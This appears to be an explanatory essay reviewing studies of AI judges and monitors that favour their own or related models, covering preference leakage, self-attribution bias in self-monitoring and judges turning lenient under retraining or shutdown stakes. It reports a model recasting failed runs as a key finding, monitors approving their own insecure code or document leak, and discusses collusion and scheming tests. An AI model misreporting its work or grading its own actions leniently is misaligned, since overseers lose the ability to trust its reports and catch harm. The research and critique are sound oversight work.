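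In the main experiment, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 requests. The team trained a separate student copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. It used versions of both student models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that they would not start with another teacher's habits. Each pair of students with the same base model but different teachers then answered the same questions, and both of their teachers judged the answers. The questions came from Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 easier ones.

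The preference leakage score for teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii} - \bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right]$$

Here $w_{ii}$ is the win rate that teacher $i$ gives its own student, and $\bar{w}_i$ is the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 percent and Gemini gives that student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the score is 10/50, or 20 percent. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points. The same gap gives a higher score when the students are unevenly matched, such as 31 percent when their average win rates are 80 and 20 percent.

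Averaged over the two sets of questions, the scores were:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but all the high scores involve Gemini, and the score measures only how far two judges disagree. Gemini might be the only one of the three that favours its students. Or all three might do so, but GPT-4o and Llama judge so similarly that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. The second explanation would fit the evidence that strong models from different companies often resemble each other.

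The researchers then varied the relationship between the data writer and the judge, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different requests | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

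The second and third rows involve two generations of training. One Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and another was trained on that model's answers. The judge's preference was almost as strong after the second generation as after the first. These rows don't test the feedback loop, because no judge graded or selected answers between the generations.

The last row may make distantly related models look safer than they are. Its judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are much older models, and the score would be close to zero for any two judges that were guessing.

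### Learning from verdicts instead of text

In these experiments the students trained on text written by their teachers. A separate test is closer to how judge models produce rewards. The students first trained on answers written by people, then had DPO training on either GPT-4o's or Gemini's verdicts about pairs of answers. The leakage score was 7.7 percent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 percent on AlpacaEval, an average of 5.2 percent, though the AlpacaEval figure could easily be chance. The results suggest that one round of training on a judge's verdicts can move a model slightly towards that judge's preferences, but much less than training on the judge's own text does.

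Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, since a difference in taste isn't necessarily a mistake. They used pairs in which one answer came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. This is better evidence of unfair grades, although GPT-4 may have made more mistakes on the comparisons that the students lost because those were closer. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6, and with a prompt meant to reduce the bias it was 18.3.

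### Why leakage is hard to detect

Most developers don't disclose who wrote a model's training data, and the model's name doesn't show it. A rule against grading models from the same developer would not stop GPT-4o from grading a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. The equivalent in sport would be a skater who competes for one country after years with another country's coaches.

Li and colleagues also mixed the teachers' answers with data from other sources, with the teachers' answers making up 10 to 70 percent of the mix. The leakage score rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

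When asked whether their own student had written an answer, the three judges were right 41 to 53 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The students' writing therefore contains clear traces of their teachers, and the judges seem to respond to some of these traces without being able to identify the source. This is easier to explain by taste or predictability than by recognition.

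Style and layout carry part of the effect. The researchers had a small Qwen model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time:

| Judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

At least half of the leakage remained after each rewrite. Combining the rewrites might remove more but would be more likely to change the content.

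Smaller student models generally had higher leakage scores than larger ones. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on programming and writing, so the bias is strongest where a developer is least likely to have an answer key that would expose it.

### Grades in published evaluations

Li and colleagues checked whether these biases affect a real leaderboard by comparing models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an early version of GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote. The judge ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval, and three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on average. The researchers conclude that preference leakage can affect rankings more than self-preference does.

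Four models are weak evidence for that conclusion. The three Vicuna models gained a total of four places, and a model near the top of both lists has little room to rise. The comparison also has no control group of unrelated models, some of which must rank higher on AlpacaEval because the two lists differ. It illustrates how leakage could appear on a leaderboard but does not establish that leakage changed these models' ranks.

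Developers often use their own models as graders in evaluations, but this doesn't always lead to favouritism. When OpenAI had a GPT-5 judge choose among four GPT-5 attempts at a task, there was no other model's work to mark down. The risk is greater when a judge compares its own output with another model's.

Even then, a model might choose its own worse work only because it can't detect the flaws. The strongest models still produce flawed work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

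*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round of the same project, suggests how poor judgment could pass for self-preference. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer drew a simple one. A model that fails to recognise the simple chart as better will choose the cluttered one whoever drew it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent with gaps in judgment like these might keep its own draft over a colleague's better one without favouring its own work as such.

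### Models that check their own actions

A monitor is a model that reviews an agent's actions and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Sometimes the same model acts as both agent and monitor, as when a coding agent reviews its own changes before a developer accepts them.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation shows it as the model's own. In the baseline, the user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. They kept the action the same across conditions, so a preference for a certain style can't explain a difference in ratings.

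The team tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. One set of tasks asked for repairs to real software, and the software's own tests then provided a gold label. The measure was the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen faulty one:

| How the monitor saw GPT-5's code | GPT-5 as monitor | Claude Sonnet 4 as monitor |
|---|---|---|
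| In a new conversation | 0.99 | – |
| After a follow-up question | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | 0.99 |

For GPT-5, the share of such pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 or 11 in 100. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty code, which a monitor is supposed to catch.

The figure of 0.99 is compatible with the finding of Pombal and colleagues that GPT-5 passed a large share of its own failing code. The measure depends only on the order of the ratings, so a monitor that inflated all its ratings of its own work equally would get the same score. The high figure also suggests that the faulty repairs were fairly easy to spot.

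In another test, the researchers planted comments in the software that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. In one of these settings, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had itself just leaked the document. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting the model reason more had no consistent effect.

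Telling a monitor that it or another model had written the code made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, roughly in line with the modest effect of author labels that Chae and colleagues found. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more, mostly when the model really had produced the action.

That last detail creates a problem for testing, because developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of actions that other models or people produced. Such a test gives results like Claude Sonnet 4's 0.99 on GPT-5's code, from which a developer couldn't tell that a monitor might do worse on its own code. A fairly simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating, though this takes more compute because the model has to process the material again.

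These failures occurred in staged tests, not in deployed systems. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without being tricked into it. How much the bias matters in a long working session is unknown.

### Whether models favour strategically

A monitor that is lenient toward its own actions has the same effect as one that colludes with the agent. But Khullar and colleagues consider the models they tested very unlikely to be scheming, and warn that such leniency is not strong evidence of scheming. One way to test for scheming is to vary what the model is told its verdict will decide, which is similar to the start-order test in skating.

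Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, did this with three judges and 1,520 fixed answers. The judges labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The baseline instructions didn't mention consequences. In the other conditions, the instructions said either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. A judge that gives weight to public safety should be stricter in the last case.

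The largest effects were on borderline answers, which contained harmful information in a harmless-looking form. The table gives the percentage that each judge labelled unsafe on two standard sets of safety questions:

| Judge and question set | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
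| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

On HarmBench, every judge became more lenient under every kind of stakes. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was consistently more lenient, and Qwen's verdicts stayed the same or became slightly stricter. Gupta and colleagues present the leniency as consistent across judges, a stronger claim than these figures support. The three comparisons in each row also share one baseline, so if that baseline were high by chance, all three would look lenient.

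The judges don't seem to have been acting very strategically. The threat of permanent shutdown generally had no more effect than the threat of retraining, and the prospect of wide deployment made judges more lenient on HarmBench when it should have made them careful. The researchers suggest that any mention of consequences triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. But the effect may have come from the length of the added text and not from the consequences it described, because the baseline instructions were a single sentence and no condition added a paragraph of similar length about something unimportant.

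The team searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the stakes and found none in 4,560 verdicts. It concludes that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have missed something.

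The experiment wasn't designed to test whether judges favour themselves or related models, but it allows a rough check. Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the plainly safe answers and was also one of the judges. If it favoured its own work, its verdicts on those answers should have become more lenient than another judge's when stakes were introduced. Averaged over the three kinds of stakes and both sets of safety questions, the share of these answers labelled unsafe fell by 0.9 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3. This shows no sign of self-preference, although Qwen wasn't told that it had written the answers, and safe answers left little room for more lenient verdicts.

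No study seems to have tested strategic favouritism in models as directly as Liu and Shen tested it in skating judges. Such a test would have to vary both the author of the answers and the stakes. A researcher could tell a judge model truthfully which answers came from its own family, then vary at random whether the candidate was close to a pass mark or far from it. Only a strategic judge should favour its own family more when a few extra points could change the result.
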